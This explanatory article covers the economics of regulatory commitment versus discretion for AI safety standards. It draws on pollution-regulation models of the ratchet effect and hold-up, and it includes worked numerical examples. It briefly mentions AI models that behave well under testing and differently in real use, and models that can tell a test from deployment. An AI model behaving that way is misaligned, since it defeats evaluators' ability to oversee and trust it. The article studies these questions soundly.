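# Regulatory commitment to future safety standards and safety research spending by AI firms

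## Who moves first: the regulator or the firm

A regulator that wants firms to be safer than they currently know how to be can set the requirement first and leave firms to find a way to meet it, or it can wait to see what methods firms develop and then set the requirement. Economists call the first option regulatory commitment. They have studied this choice since the 1990s, mostly for air and water pollution, and governments now face it over artificial intelligence (AI).

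Suppose a company that develops large AI models is deciding whether this year's research budget should fund a method for detecting models that behave well when testers examine them and differently when the public uses them. A law may require such detection in three years. If the company funds the research and the law never comes, it will have paid for something most customers won't notice. If the law comes and the company has no method, it may have to withdraw products. The research could also lead to the law, if it succeeds and the regulator sees that detection works and requires it of everyone. The company therefore has to set its budget according to what it expects the regulator to do, even though the regulator's decision will depend partly on that budget.

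Safety research here means putting money, staff or computing power into methods that make AI systems less likely to cause harm. A safety standard is a level of safety that the law requires every developer to meet, whatever method it uses.

### Why developers underinvest without regulation

Whether the regulator or the firm moves first matters mainly if developers do less safety research than society needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, gives reasons to think they do. Many harms from AI fall on people who neither build the system nor buy it. When someone uses a model to make intimate images of a person without consent, for example, the harm to the victim doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Courts could in principle make the developer compensate the victim, but harms are hard to trace to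 a design choice, and several companies usually stand between the model and the victim. Competition adds to the problem, since a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival.

A further reason is that competitors can copy research results. *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) sets out the general argument for clean technology. Firms pollute too much because others bear some of the harm, and they invent too little because others get some of the benefit. Cleaner processes suffer from both problems, which makes them "doubly underprovided by markets". A spillover is the part of a firm's research results that other firms can use without paying. Firms may also do too much research in order to take profits from one another, but the evidence the paper cites suggests that spillovers outweigh this effect.

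Trout (2025) applies the argument to AI in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Algorithms leak to competitors more easily than machinery does, and exploratory safety research has large upfront costs, so he expects the shortfall to be worst for exploratory research and smaller for refinements of established techniques.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and it based its case on theory and evidence from other industries. Trout cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. The survey measures opinion, and Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

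Firms also have commercial reasons to do safety research. Trout himself notes that customers dislike chatbots that make things up, so a firm that fixed this would gain a large advantage. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. Competition generally leads those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The supplier may still invest too little, because it cannot charge for all the value its safety work creates. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. These arguments suggest that underinvestment is most likely for rare and severe harms that customers never see before buying, and much less certain for ordinary product faults.

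### Commitment, discretion and time inconsistency

Commitment means the regulator fixes the standard, or a rule for setting it, before firms do the research, and cannot change it afterwards. Discretion means the regulator sets or revises the standard after seeing what the research has produced. A policy is time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce but is no longer the best one to carry out once firms have acted on it.

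The idea comes from general economic policy. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, defined discretionary policy as choosing, at each moment, whatever is best given the current situation. They argued that this can go wrong even when everyone agrees on the goal and policymakers know exactly what their actions will do, because people foresee the later choice and act on it beforehand. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example of a government that would like people to believe it will never bail out flood victims. Once a flood has destroyed people's houses, a bailout is the decent thing to do, and the public knows this in advance.

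The same thing can happen with safety research. For example, suppose the public would gain 90, in any unit of money, from a strict standard. Meeting the standard would cost a developer 100 with today's methods and 30 with a new one, which would cost 50 to research. The best outcome is research followed by the strict standard, for a net gain of 90 − 50 − 30 = 10.

Under commitment, the developer chooses to do the research, because research and compliance together cost it 80, while compliance without research costs it 100. Under discretion, it does no research. Without research, the regulator compares a benefit of 90 with a compliance cost of 100 and drops the standard, so the developer pays nothing. With research, the regulator compares 90 with 30 and imposes the standard, so the developer pays 80 for research and compliance. Economists call it a ratchet effect when a firm holds back because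 success would lead the regulator to demand more of it.

The example makes commitment look better than it is because it assumes the research always works. If the research has only a 75 per cent chance of success, a developer facing a committed standard still does it, because the expected cost is 50 + 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 100 = 97.5, just under the 100 it would cost to comply without research. But the public gains only 90 from the standard, so society is 7.5 worse off than with no standard. Committing lets the regulator influence research but prevents it from acting on the results.

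Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. Commitment complicates this dilemma because some of the evidence a regulator is waiting for will come from firms, and how much they produce depends on how they expect the regulator to use it.

### Four possible timings

"Before" and "after" are too coarse for the models, because a safety method passes through several stages. Somebody does the research, the owner of the method sets a price for it, other firms decide whether to adopt it, and those firms then choose how much pollution (or risk) to remove. The economist Till Requate (2005), in *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments*, a survey of the theory up to that year, distinguishes four points at which the regulator can enter. With the detection method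 from the opening case they look like this:

- Timing A, a fixed level before research. The regulator announces in 2026 that from 2029 every developer must catch 95 per cent of models that behave differently under test.
- Timing B, a menu of levels before research. The regulator announces in 2026 that the level will be 95 per cent if someone has built a reliable detector by 2029, and 60 per cent if nobody has. This is a contingent rule, a standard announced in several versions, each tied to a stated research outcome.
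- Timing C, a level set after research but before adoption. The regulator waits until it knows whether the detector works, then fixes the level, and developers decide whether to install the detector.
- Timing D, a level set after adoption. The regulator waits until it has also seen how many developers use the detector.

A and B count as commitment. C and D count as discretion here because the regulator reacts to the researcher's results in both, although under C it has at least made a binding commitment to the firms that adopt.

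*Timing and Commitment of Environmental Policy, Adoption of New Technology* (Requate, 2005), the source of the four timings, finds that a menu of tax rates gives the highest welfare. Part of this follows from the set-up, because a regulator with a menu can copy A by setting the same level for every research outcome, and can copy C by writing down in advance the levels it would choose later. But in this model the researcher sells its method to others and earns more when the rules raise demand for it. If a developer must meet the standard itself, a menu that is strict after success and lenient after failure would reward it for failing, just as discretion does.

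Requate also distinguishes these regulators from a myopic one, who does not foresee new technology and sets policy at a level suited to the old technology. Much of the early literature assumed a myopic regulator.

### From pollution to AI

The pollution models need translating before anyone can use them for AI. The nearest equivalents are these:

| In the pollution models | In AI |
|---|---|
| Emissions | Harm, or risk of harm, from AI systems |
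| Emission standard | Safety standard |
| Abatement technology (a filter, a cleaner process) | Safety method (a detector, a training technique) |
| Polluting firm | AI developer |
| Supplier that invents and sells abatement technology | Outside firm that invents and sells safety methods |
| Adoption | A developer builds the method into its systems |
| Emission tax | A charge that rises with the harm a system does |

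In pollution control, inventors and polluters are mostly different firms. Requate cites a count in which the machinery industry developed 81 per cent of innovations for cleaning up air emissions but itself used only 5 per cent. AI developers, however, also do safety research for their own models, so the term "research sector" covers everyone who develops safety methods: the developers, outside suppliers, universities and public institutes.

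The economic models fit AI least well on measurement. A regulator can measure a chimney's emissions in tonnes. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, and that results from tests before release often fail to predict what happens in use. Some AI models can tell a test from real use. A requirement to catch 95 per cent of misbehaving models might therefore become a requirement to score 95 per cent on a known test. This makes commitment difficult, because the regulator has to specify a level years ahead. It also makes discretion difficult, because the economic models assume that the regulator observes what the research has achieved and, under timing D, also knows the damage and the cost of avoiding it. A menu is affected most, because it requires the regulator both to specify levels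 in advance and to observe what the research has achieved.

Safety research can also make AI systems more capable. This partly parallels Requate's distinction, in the pollution literature, between end-of-pipe filters and changes to the production process. A content filter on a chatbot resembles an end-of-pipe filter because it blocks some harmful output, uses extra computing power and adds little else for the customer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's training, is closer to a new process because developers use it to make models both less harmful and more helpful. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to work on such methods whatever the law requires. A standard that led them to do more of this work might also speed up the development of the capabilities that worry the regulator. Ordinary models of abatement do not include this side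 effect.

### The survey's conclusion and its reach

Requate summarizes the theory as showing that timing and commitment are not crucial for the adoption of new technology under competitive conditions, but that commitment strengthens incentives if the research sector has market power. A firm has market power here if its own choices can influence prices or the policy itself. The competitive result rests on models in which each firm is too small to change what the regulator does, and the market power result rests largely on models with a single inventor.

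The two statements have different subjects. The one about competitive markets concerns firms adopting a method that already exists, so it does not by itself show that timing is harmless for the research that produces the method. Requate is also more guarded about imperfect markets in general, where he finds the policy conclusions "less clear cut".

Most of the models also concern taxes and tradable permits, while AI laws are more likely to take the form of standards. Requate tabulates eleven models of research and its diffusion. Four include any standard, and two of those combine it with a tax. Only Ian Parry's 1998 model compares different timings for a standard without a tax, and it combines the standard with an output quota. Requate's survey discusses standards more fully for models in which the technology already exists, but the regulator in those models is also usually myopic.

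This gap matters because a standard affects a firm differently from a tax. Let C₀ be the cost of meeting a given standard with the old method, C₁ the cost with the new one, and F the fixed cost of installing the new one. A firm adopts the new method when C₀ − C₁ is greater than F. This saving grows as the standard tightens, so if all firms are alike, none adopts below a certain level of strictness and all adopt above it. Once a firm meets the standard, it gains nothing under it from becoming safer, whereas under a tax it would gain from every further improvement.

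Later work suggests that whether commitment is better than discretion can depend on the policy instrument. *Adoption incentives and environmental policy timing under asymmetric information*, by D'Amato and Dijkstra, considers a single firm that knows more than the regulator about the cost of a cleaner technology. Commitment generally gives higher welfare than discretion when the regulator limits the quantity of emissions, but lower welfare when it taxes them. A safety standard is more like an emissions limit than a tax, so this result favours commitment for a lone developer. Models of AI do not settle the question. For instance, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) takes the minimum level of safety as given and assumes that companies know it before they invest, so it does not compare commitment with discretion.

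Economists hold three views on whether the regulator should move first. Some argue that it must commit to a standard when only one or a few firms do the research, because those firms would otherwise do less of it to keep the later standard low. Others argue that timing matters little when many firms compete, because no single firm can influence the regulator. A third group argues that discretion can work as well as commitment, or better, when a few firms face a tax, because they may do extra research to lower the later tax.

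## The case for commitment: one developer doing its own research

The view that a regulator must commit rests mainly on the ratchet effect, which is easiest to see with a developer that does its own safety research and has no competitors.

*Innovation under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* (Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné, 1995) compares the ratchet effect to life in a prisoner-of-war camp. If prisoners work hard at first, the guards see how much they can do and increase their workload. Prisoners who understand this therefore work slowly from the start. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) credits the first formal models to Freixas and colleagues in 1985 and to Laffont and Tirole in 1988.

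With a safety standard, the effect works like this:

1. The developer's research makes any given level of safety cheaper to reach.
2. The regulator compares the lower cost with the benefit to the public, which hasn't changed, and finds that a stricter standard is now worthwhile.
3. The regulator raises the standard.
4. The developer pays to meet the stricter standard and loses much of what the research had saved.
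5. Because it foresaw all this, the developer did less research than it would have done under a fixed standard.

As Kydland and Prescott argued of policy in general, the trouble doesn't come from a bad regulator.

### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers and is not taken from a published model. Each unit of a safety standard s is worth 8 to society. A developer that has done k units of research pays s²/2 − ks to meet the standard. Each extra unit of strictness therefore costs more than the last, and research lowers the cost of every unit by k. The research costs 5k²/2. The developer earns nothing from being safer and wants to minimize its total cost.

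Under discretion, the regulator waits to see k and then picks the standard that maximises 8s − s²/2 + ks. It ignores the cost of the research, because the developer has already spent that money. Its best choice is s = 8 + k.

If the developer does no research, the standard is 8 and compliance costs it 32. One unit of research would cut the cost of meeting that standard to 24, but the regulator would then raise the standard to 9, and the compliance cost would rise to 31.5. The developer would have spent 2.5 on research to save 0.5. With k units of research, its total cost is 32 + 2k², so it does none. Yet one unit would raise society's net gain from 32 to 38.

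Under commitment, the regulator promises a standard s and the developer takes it as given. The developer's cheapest choice of research is k = s/5, for a total cost of 0.4s². The regulator knows this and promises s = 10, which maximises 8s − 0.4s². The developer then chooses k = 2.

| | Discretion | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (s) | 8 | 10 |
| Research (k) | 0 | 2 |
| Value of the standard to society | 64 | 80 |
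| Cost of meeting the standard | 32 | 30 |
| Cost of the research | 0 | 10 |
| Developer's total bill | 32 | 40 |
| Society's net gain | 32 | 40 |

Commitment makes society better off by 8 but raises the developer's costs by 8. The developer would therefore prefer a regulator that cannot commit, and has a reason to oppose any law that would stop the regulator from changing its mind.

A regulator with discretion would also choose the promised standard of 10 if it saw research of 2, so the regulator has no reason to break its promise to a developer that has done the research. It has a reason only when the developer has done none. Meeting a standard of 10 would then cost the developer 50, and society's net gain would be 30. Cutting the standard to 8 would raise the net gain to 32. Commitment therefore requires a regulator that is willing to give up 2 of net gain by enforcing the standard against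 a developer that isn't ready for it.

The value of commitment depends on how productive the research is. If the research cost 3k²/2 instead of 5k²/2, the best standard to promise would be 12, and the developer would do research of 4. Society's net gain would then be 48, while under discretion it would still be 32.

### Puller's model of a monopoly

The economist Steven Puller put the same logic into a model where firms also sell a product. The game in Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, has four stages:

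1. The regulator announces a standard for all firms in the industry.
2. The firms choose how much research to do to make compliance cheaper.
3. The regulator sees the results and may change the standard.
4. The firms learn the final standard and compete for customers.

With commitment, the game is the same but has no stage 3. A stricter standard raises the cost of every unit a firm sells, so it also raises prices and lowers sales, and the regulator takes both effects into account. Everyone knows all the costs and benefits, and the results of research spending are certain.

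When there is only one firm, Puller's condition for how much research it does has three terms:

saving on the current standard = cost of the stricter standard that follows + cost of the research

Each term is the effect of a little more research. In the worked example under discretion, the terms are 8 + k, 8 and 5k, so the condition is 8 + k = 8 + 5k, which holds only when k is zero. Commitment removes the middle term, and with a standard of 10 the condition becomes 10 = 5k, so k is 2.

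To get numbers, Puller has to assume particular formulas and solve them by computer. The standard x is the share of the harm from each unit of output that the firm must remove. Meeting it adds 0.15x + 0.09x² − 0.25xk to the cost of each unit (writing k for research again), and the research costs 0.4k². For a monopolist he finds the following:

| | No regulation | Discretion | Commitment | Regulator chooses the research as well |
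|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Research | 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Welfare | 0.175 | 0.221 | 0.229 | 0.230 |
| Share of the possible gain | – | 83% | 98% | 100% |

As in the worked example, the monopolist does no research when the regulator cannot commit. It also earns more, with a profit of about 0.173 without commitment and 0.162 with it, calculated from Puller's formulas.

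Puller chose these parameter values to illustrate the effect rather than taking them from a real industry. He warns that the results are sensitive to both the values and the formulas, and he doesn't try to generalise. The direction of the effects is therefore more informative than their size, and even the finding of no research at all may not hold in other settings.

Losing all the research forfeits only about a sixth of the possible gain, leaving 83 per cent, because this monopolist can already remove 77 per cent of the harm at a tolerable price with existing methods. A regulator that cannot commit would lose much more where existing methods achieve very little, which may be the case for detecting AI models that behave well only under test. Puller suggests that, for monopolies, the incentive to suppress research may justify public funding for it.

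### When the regulator doesn't know what is possible

In Puller's model, the regulator knows exactly what the firm could achieve, but real regulators usually don't. According to Puller's summary, *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) analyses a regulator that has incomplete information about the industry's potential to innovate and cannot commit to a standard in advance. The industry, which chooses its research jointly, then has an incentive to invest too little, because poor results make it look less capable than it is and the regulator demands less of it.

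In the worked example, a developer already has a method worth k = 2 and has already paid for it. If the regulator knows about the method, it sets a standard of 10 and the developer pays 30 to comply. If the regulator believes that no method exists, it sets a standard of 8, and the developer pays only 16 because it can use the method secretly. Since concealment nearly halves its compliance cost, a developer in this position may do research and hide it, or avoid visible research if it can't keep the results secret.

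Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, describes Yao's argument differently. He cites a 1985 draft and groups it with models in which the government can commit to enforcing its regulations. The two descriptions may be compatible if Yao's regulator reliably enforces the current standard but can't commit in advance to the next one.

In the worked example, the ratchet effect disappears if the regulator knows what research would cost the developer but can't see how much the developer has done. The developer can't lower the standard by doing less research, because the regulator wouldn't notice. The regulator expects research of 2 and sets a standard of 10, and a developer facing a standard of 10 does research of 2. This is the same outcome as under commitment, but it requires no promise. The result no longer holds if the regulator is also unsure what the developer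 is capable of, because a claim that the research failed then becomes believable.

AI probably fits Yao's assumptions better than Puller's. Even developers have trouble measuring how safe a system is, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether a research programme failed despite serious effort or because the developer put little effort into it.

One remedy is for regulators to learn more. In *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, advises them to understand an industry's technical and economic problems well enough to assess them independently. This would make it harder for a developer to pass off low effort as low ability. It wouldn't remove the ratchet effect, though, because the monopolist in Puller's model does no research even though the regulator knows everything.

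### What the developer expects

The ratchet effect also requires a developer that looks ahead. Suppose the developer in the worked example believes that the standard will stay at 8 whatever it does. It chooses a research level of 1.6, and the regulator then raises the standard to 9.6. Society's net gain is about 39.7, almost as much as under commitment. Discretion works well here because the developer doesn't expect the increase. The regulator probably can't surprise it again, and a large AI company that follows legislation closely may anticipate the first increase.

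A developer may also doubt a promise. If the regulator promises a standard of 10 but the developer sees an even chance that the regulator will later revise it to suit the research, the developer does research of about 1.1 instead of 2.

Kleit, who worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, studied this kind of doubt. US carmakers had asked for relief from fuel economy standards in 1984 and 1985, and the government granted it, but only after the model years in question had begun. In his model, a legislature sets a standard, and a firm can either prepare early through research or comply later in a more expensive way, as a carmaker might by restricting which cars it sells. The agency always wants to enforce the standard. The executive would relax it for an unprepared firm, because enforcement would then cost society too much, but may lack the power to overrule the agency. The firm doesn't know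 whether the executive has that power.

A firm does no early research if it is certain of relief and the full amount if it is certain of enforcement. In the last period of the game, a firm that is uncertain does part of that amount. If early and late compliance are equally expensive, Kleit's formula implies that an even chance of relief cuts early research by a third.

In the period before that, the executive has to think about its reputation, because granting relief once shows the firm that the executive can do so again. The firm then either does all the research or falls so far short that an executive with the power to grant relief will certainly grant it. In Kleit's numerical examples, the firm does all the research only if it thinks the chance that the executive can grant relief is below a threshold, which ranges from about 0.15 to 0.55. The threshold is lower when the government cares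 less about the future, as it might just before an election. Kleit concludes that a government may have to be less "reasonable" for its standards to work.

He also points out that the simplest version of the theory fails. It predicts that firms will ignore any standard the government would regret enforcing, but US carmakers installed pollution controls in the 1970s, after loud complaints and some delay. Kleit's explanation is that firms could not count on the government to act in the public's interest when deciding whether to enforce the standards.

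A promise to enforce a very strict standard is harder to believe. *Technology Forcing* (1990), a law journal commentary, argues that when regulators demand too much, firms can count on someone stepping in to relieve them. In the worked example, if the developer has done no research, society loses 2 when the regulator enforces a standard of 10 instead of relaxing it to 8. If the standard is 12, the loss is 8. So a regulator that sets a stricter standard to get more research also gives the developer more reason to expect relief.

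Models of AI safety tend to leave out this problem. Tsoy, for example, assumes the regulator can run a proper audit backed by large enough fines, and finds that regulation then increases investment in safety. A developer that expected the regulator to waive the fines would have less reason to invest.

### Threats without commitment

Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné argue that a government can get a single firm to innovate without committing to anything. In their model, the strict standard already exists abroad, and in each period the government decides whether to adopt it or wait. If it waits, the firm decides whether to work on its own clean technology, which takes two successful steps to complete. If the government adopts the standard before the firm has finished, the firm must license a foreign technology, which is its worst outcome.

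When the research is cheap enough, the firm does it without any pressure, and when it is too expensive, the government regulates at once. At costs in between, the government regulates with some probability in each period, just high enough to make the research worthwhile for the firm. The firm can't tell when the standard will come and can protect itself only by finishing the technology. The government never wants to depart from this policy, so it doesn't need the power to commit. The threat of regulation weakens as the firm makes progress and disappears once the remaining research is profitable in itself.

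This reverses the incentive in the ratchet models, where an unprepared firm gets a more lenient standard. Here, such a firm risks having to meet the full standard when it is least able to. The difference arises because Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné assume that the government would rather regulate an unprepared firm than leave things as they are. That is plausible when the firm can license a working technology from abroad, but a developer at the frontier of AI may have no such technology to buy. The threat to require a reliable detector is then much weaker, since carrying it out could mean taking useful products off the market.

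The threat also weakens as the government places more value on a successful domestic technology, so the firm becomes less likely to develop one. The paper describes such governments as "taken hostage". A government that sees its leading AI developer as a national asset could end up in the same position.

### A firm without competitors

The models behind the case for commitment assume a single firm, or an industry that acts as one. In Yao's model, carmakers choose their research jointly. Real competitors sometimes act together too. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied three German carmakers that colluded to make their emission controls less effective, and estimate that the extra pollution reduced welfare by between €0.73 billion and €2.51 billion. But the carmakers were avoiding penalties under existing rules, not trying to influence a future standard. Their collusion makes joint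 restraint plausible but doesn't show that a ratchet effect caused it.

If companies don't collude, one that holds back a safety method to keep the standard low risks a rival developing it and gaining an advantage when the regulator tightens the rules. In Puller's model, this almost eliminates the loss from discretion when there are two firms. *Turning the Ratchet* finds a similar effect in employment, where an employer that deals with several workers at once can recover some of its ability to keep promises. In research described by Carnegie Mellon University, rules that respond to the industry's capability can encourage new green technology more than rules that ignore it. Kleit is more sceptical, arguing that having many firms makes enforcement easier only if their costs differ, because identical firms face much the same choice as a monopolist.

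These models also assume that the lone developer's only gain from safety is lower compliance costs. If each unit of research in the worked example also added 4 in sales, the developer would do one unit even under discretion. The ratchet effect should therefore matter less for methods that also make a product more useful, such as training a model on people's ratings, and more for methods that customers never notice. Even for those methods, the argument applies to a standard, and a tax on harm can reverse the result.

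## The case for commitment: a dominant seller of safety technology

The ratchet effect discourages safety research by a developer that has to meet the standard itself. A strict standard benefits a firm that invents a safety method and sells it to developers, because it brings the firm customers. But the firm worries that after it has paid for the research, the regulator will relax the standard or find another way to push down the method's price. Economists call this hold-up, where one side withholds an investment because the other could take the gain afterwards.

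In pollution control, a few large suppliers take most of the business. Sans (2019) cites a report on European environmental suppliers in which 10 per cent of the companies earned almost 80 per cent of the revenue. The main economic models simplify further by assuming a single inventor that holds a patent and charges each user a licence fee.

### What a buyer will pay

The fee cannot exceed what the method saves the buyer in compliance costs, so the standard determines the reward for research. Suppose ten developers will face either a strict standard or a relaxed one, with these made-up figures for each developer:

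| | Strict standard | Relaxed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the public | 90 | 35 |
| Compliance cost with existing methods | 100 | 30 |
| Compliance cost with the new method, before the fee | 30 | 25 |
| Highest possible licence fee | 70 | 5 |

The research costs 400 and is certain to work. If the regulator has announced the strict standard and everyone believes it, the seller can collect up to 700, so it does the research. If the seller sees an even chance that the regulator will relax the standard before developers buy, it expects at most 375 and doesn't do the research. Society then gains at most 50, from the relaxed standard, instead of the 200 it would have gained from the research and the strict standard together.

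The seller has good reason to worry. When it charges nearly 70, each developer still pays nearly 100 to comply, about as much as it would without the invention. A regulator that counts the fee as a cost to industry will compare 100 with 90 and want to relax the standard. The developers will encourage this, since it would cut their bills to 30.

Hold-up can occur even if the regulator avoids this temptation by treating the fee as a transfer from developers to the seller, which makes society neither richer nor poorer.

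### How a government can take the value of a patent

Laffont and Tirole (1996), in *Pollution permits and environmental innovation*, showed that a patent may not protect an inventor from the government. In their model, a firm may pollute only if it holds a permit, and a single inventor may discover a device that removes all pollution and costs nothing to install. Events happen in this order:

1. The inventor chooses how much to spend on research. More spending raises the chance of success.
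2. The government sees whether the research has worked and sets the price of permits.
3. The inventor sets its licence fee.
4. Each firm buys a permit, buys a licence or stops producing.

If the research fails, the government charges for permits because pollution does harm. If it succeeds, the government gains nothing more from a high licence fee, which only stops some firms from producing even though they could now do so cleanly. The government therefore offers permits for almost nothing, and the inventor has to undercut that price to sell any licences. Every firm then uses the clean device, nobody pollutes, and the inventor earns nothing. The inventor foresees this and so does no research.

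The government eliminates the licence fee just by offering firms another legal way to produce, without copying the invention or breaking the patent.

The government could instead sell a fixed number of permits before the research and promise to issue no more. This leaves the inventor with some income, because there are too few permits for everyone. But the permits remain valid after the research succeeds, and their owners use them or sell them to others who will. The invention therefore lets more firms produce but doesn't reduce pollution. The inventor could buy the permits and retire them, but it would gain nothing, and it would lose money if issuing licences cost even a little.

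A made-up example shows the size of these effects. Suppose firms produce 12 − p units in total if each unit requires a permit or licence costing p. Each unit made without the device does harm worth 8. The inventor's chance of success, in per cent, is half the reward it expects. For simplicity, raising public money has no side effects. Without the device, the best policy is to issue four permits, which sell for 8 each.

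| Policy | Reward for success | Chance of success | Output after success | Polluting units after success | Society's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit price set after the research | 0 | 0% | – | – | 8.0 |
| Four permits sold in advance | 16 | 8% | 8 | 4 | 9.3 |
| Four options sold in advance, exercise price 5 | 35 | 17.5% | 7 | 0 | 14.0 |
| Contract to buy the invention for 64 | 64 | 32% | 12 | 0 | 18.2 |

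The third policy, also proposed by Laffont and Tirole, uses options, which give their holders the right to buy a permit later at a stated price, here 5. If the research fails, the four holders use their options and produce. If it succeeds, the inventor charges just under 5 for a licence, so the holders buy licences instead of permits. Laffont and Tirole show that options can achieve as much as a purchase contract if the government also taxes licences at the right rate.

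### Agreeing a price beforehand

Under the purchase contract, the government promises before the research begins to buy the invention at a stated price, and then licenses it to firms itself. Because the purchase price rewards the inventor, the licence fee does not have to, and the government can set the fee low enough for the device to spread.

In the example, the invention is worth 64 to society, because the net gain is 72 with it and 8 without it. A promise to pay 64 gives the inventor the right incentive. But governments raise money through taxes that discourage useful activity, so each unit of public money costs society more than one unit. If each unit costs 1.3, and research costs rise with the square of the chance of success, Laffont and Tirole's formula gives a best price of about 63 per cent of the invention's value. They call the result "second-best" because it is the best a government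 can do when public money is costly.

The contract works only if the government can describe the invention in advance, or at least recognise a success. If only one inventor can finish the work, that inventor might threaten to stop unless the government raises the price. The contract is also itself a commitment, which the government might break. Montero (2010), in *Prices vs quantities for the development of clean technologies*, points out that such contracts are rare and that a new administration may refuse to honour one signed by its predecessor.

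Laffont and Tirole also found, to their surprise, that an inventor may do better without a contract. If the government negotiates for the invention after the research has succeeded, and the inventor refuses to license it to anyone else in the meantime, the inventor gets about 1.7 times what the invention is worth, under the same cost assumptions. The government agrees because delay keeps a useful device out of use, while most of the payment is a transfer to the inventor, so society loses only the extra 0.3 on each unit paid. The government would never promise so much in advance, because the promise would cause too much research.

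So waiting doesn't always leave the inventor with nothing. Its reward depends on whether the government can threaten to do without it.

### An objection to the zero price

The result that the inventor earns nothing depends on the government setting its price before the inventor does. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that if both set prices at the same time and public money is cheap, the inventor can charge what any monopolist would. They defend this order by noting that the government could give every firm the right to buy cheap permits and commit to paying a stiff penalty if it went back on the offer.

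Montero questions the result in an unfinished draft. In his model, the inventor chooses how clean to make the technology, from slightly cleaner than the old one to pollution-free, and the government sets the number of permits instead of a price. The government can push down the licence fee only by issuing more permits, which firms will use to pollute. When the technology is very clean, a lower fee isn't worth the added pollution, so the government issues few permits and the inventor keeps much of its income. Montero finds that commitment can then make both the government and the inventor worse off, because the government wouldn't promise in advance to issue as few permits as it would choose later.

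With a tax, however, Montero's results support commitment even more strongly. A government that sets the tax after the technology is developed will set it lower the cleaner the technology is, since each firm does less harm. The inventor can charge firms no more than the tax its technology saves them, so a perfectly clean technology earns nothing. If harm from each unit is a third of the highest value any firm gets from producing, and those values are evenly spread, Montero's formula implies that the inventor will never develop a technology that removes more than about 55 per cent of emissions, even if research is free.

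Montero disagrees with Laffont and Tirole about whether the government can make a threat without carrying it out. AI regulation is more likely to work through standards than permits, so the nearest equivalent to a cheap permit would be an exemption, or a ruling that a weaker method is good enough. A regulator might push down a supplier's fee just by offering exemptions, as in Laffont and Tirole's model. But if it has to grant many of them to have any effect, and unsafe products reach the public as a result, it has a reason to hold back.

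### Why the seller can move a permit price but not a tax

Denicolò (1999), in *Pollution-Reducing Innovations under Taxes or Permits*, asked whether the choice between taxes and permits affects research. In his model, one firm does the research and many small competing firms buy the result. Taxes and permits are equivalent if the government can adjust its policy after the invention. If it commits in advance, they differ, and taxes give the stronger incentive for research when output after the invention is high enough. According to Requate's survey, Denicolò also finds that research under commitment stays below the best level with either policy.

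The permit example shows why the two policies can have different effects. Before the invention, a tax of 8 on each polluting unit is equivalent to four permits, because under either policy firms produce four units and pay 8 for each. Now suppose the government has committed to one of these policies in advance and the research succeeds.

Under the tax, the inventor charges 6, sells six licences and earns 36. Nobody pollutes, because a licence costs less than the tax. The inventor could sell more licences by lowering its fee, but the tax would stay at 8 whatever the inventor did.

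Under the permits, the inventor sells only four licences, at 4 each, and earns 16. If it sold a fifth, one more firm would no longer need a permit, the permit price would fall to 3, and buyers would pay no more than 3 for a licence. Restricting sales keeps more firms in the market for permits, which keeps the permit price, and therefore the licence fee, higher. A fixed tax removes this reason to restrict sales.

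Even with the tax, the inventor earns 36 from something that could be worth 64 to society. Firms and their customers gain another 10, which the inventor ignores when deciding how much research to do. The remaining 18 is lost because the fee of 6 keeps output at six units when twelve would be best. Commitment alone therefore doesn't produce enough research, because the inventor's reward is still smaller than the social benefit even when the government can't take it away.

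In Denicolò's model, welfare is higher under taxes than under permits when the harm from pollution is moderate, and higher under permits when the harm is high. Under a fixed standard, as under a fixed tax, selling fewer licences does not change what each buyer has to do.

### The menu

Requate compared the four timings using a similar model and found that a menu of tax rates tied to the research outcome did best. The seller in his model can influence only the chance of success, since the technology is given. If the research succeeds, the seller sets a price, and many polluting firms with different costs decide whether to buy.

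A menu can help with a standard too, as the figures for the ten developers show. Suppose the research still costs 400 but now has an 80 per cent chance of success. If the regulator commits to the strict standard whatever happens, the seller expects up to 560 and does the research. But if the research fails, each developer must spend 100 to produce a benefit of 90. Society's expected net gain is 60, only slightly more than the 50 from the relaxed standard with no research. If the regulator instead promises the strict standard after a success and the relaxed one after a failure, the seller expects the same income, and society's expected net gain rises to 90.

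This works because the seller, unlike a developer that has to comply, gains nothing from a failure, so the regulator can reduce the cost of failure without weakening the seller's incentive to succeed. The regulator still has to keep its promise after a success, when developers complain about fees of 70.

According to Requate's survey, when the regulator sets the tax after research but before adoption, the best tax is usually higher than the harm it is meant to reflect. This is because a monopolist sells too few units of the technology, and a higher tax makes more firms want it. If the regulator waits until after adoption, it is too late to influence those purchases, so it sets the tax equal to the harm. The monopolist therefore sells more when the regulator sets the tax in advance than when it waits, as Creti, Requate and Sanin (2013) note in *Commitment to environmental policy under green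 R&D strategic interaction*. In their own preliminary model, which has two competing sellers, waiting can sometimes lead to better technology.

Requate argues that a regulator with more tools could achieve the best possible outcome by combining a tax on pollution, a subsidy for each unit of the technology sold, and a tax or subsidy on the inventor's profit. Timing would still affect how much the subsidies cost.

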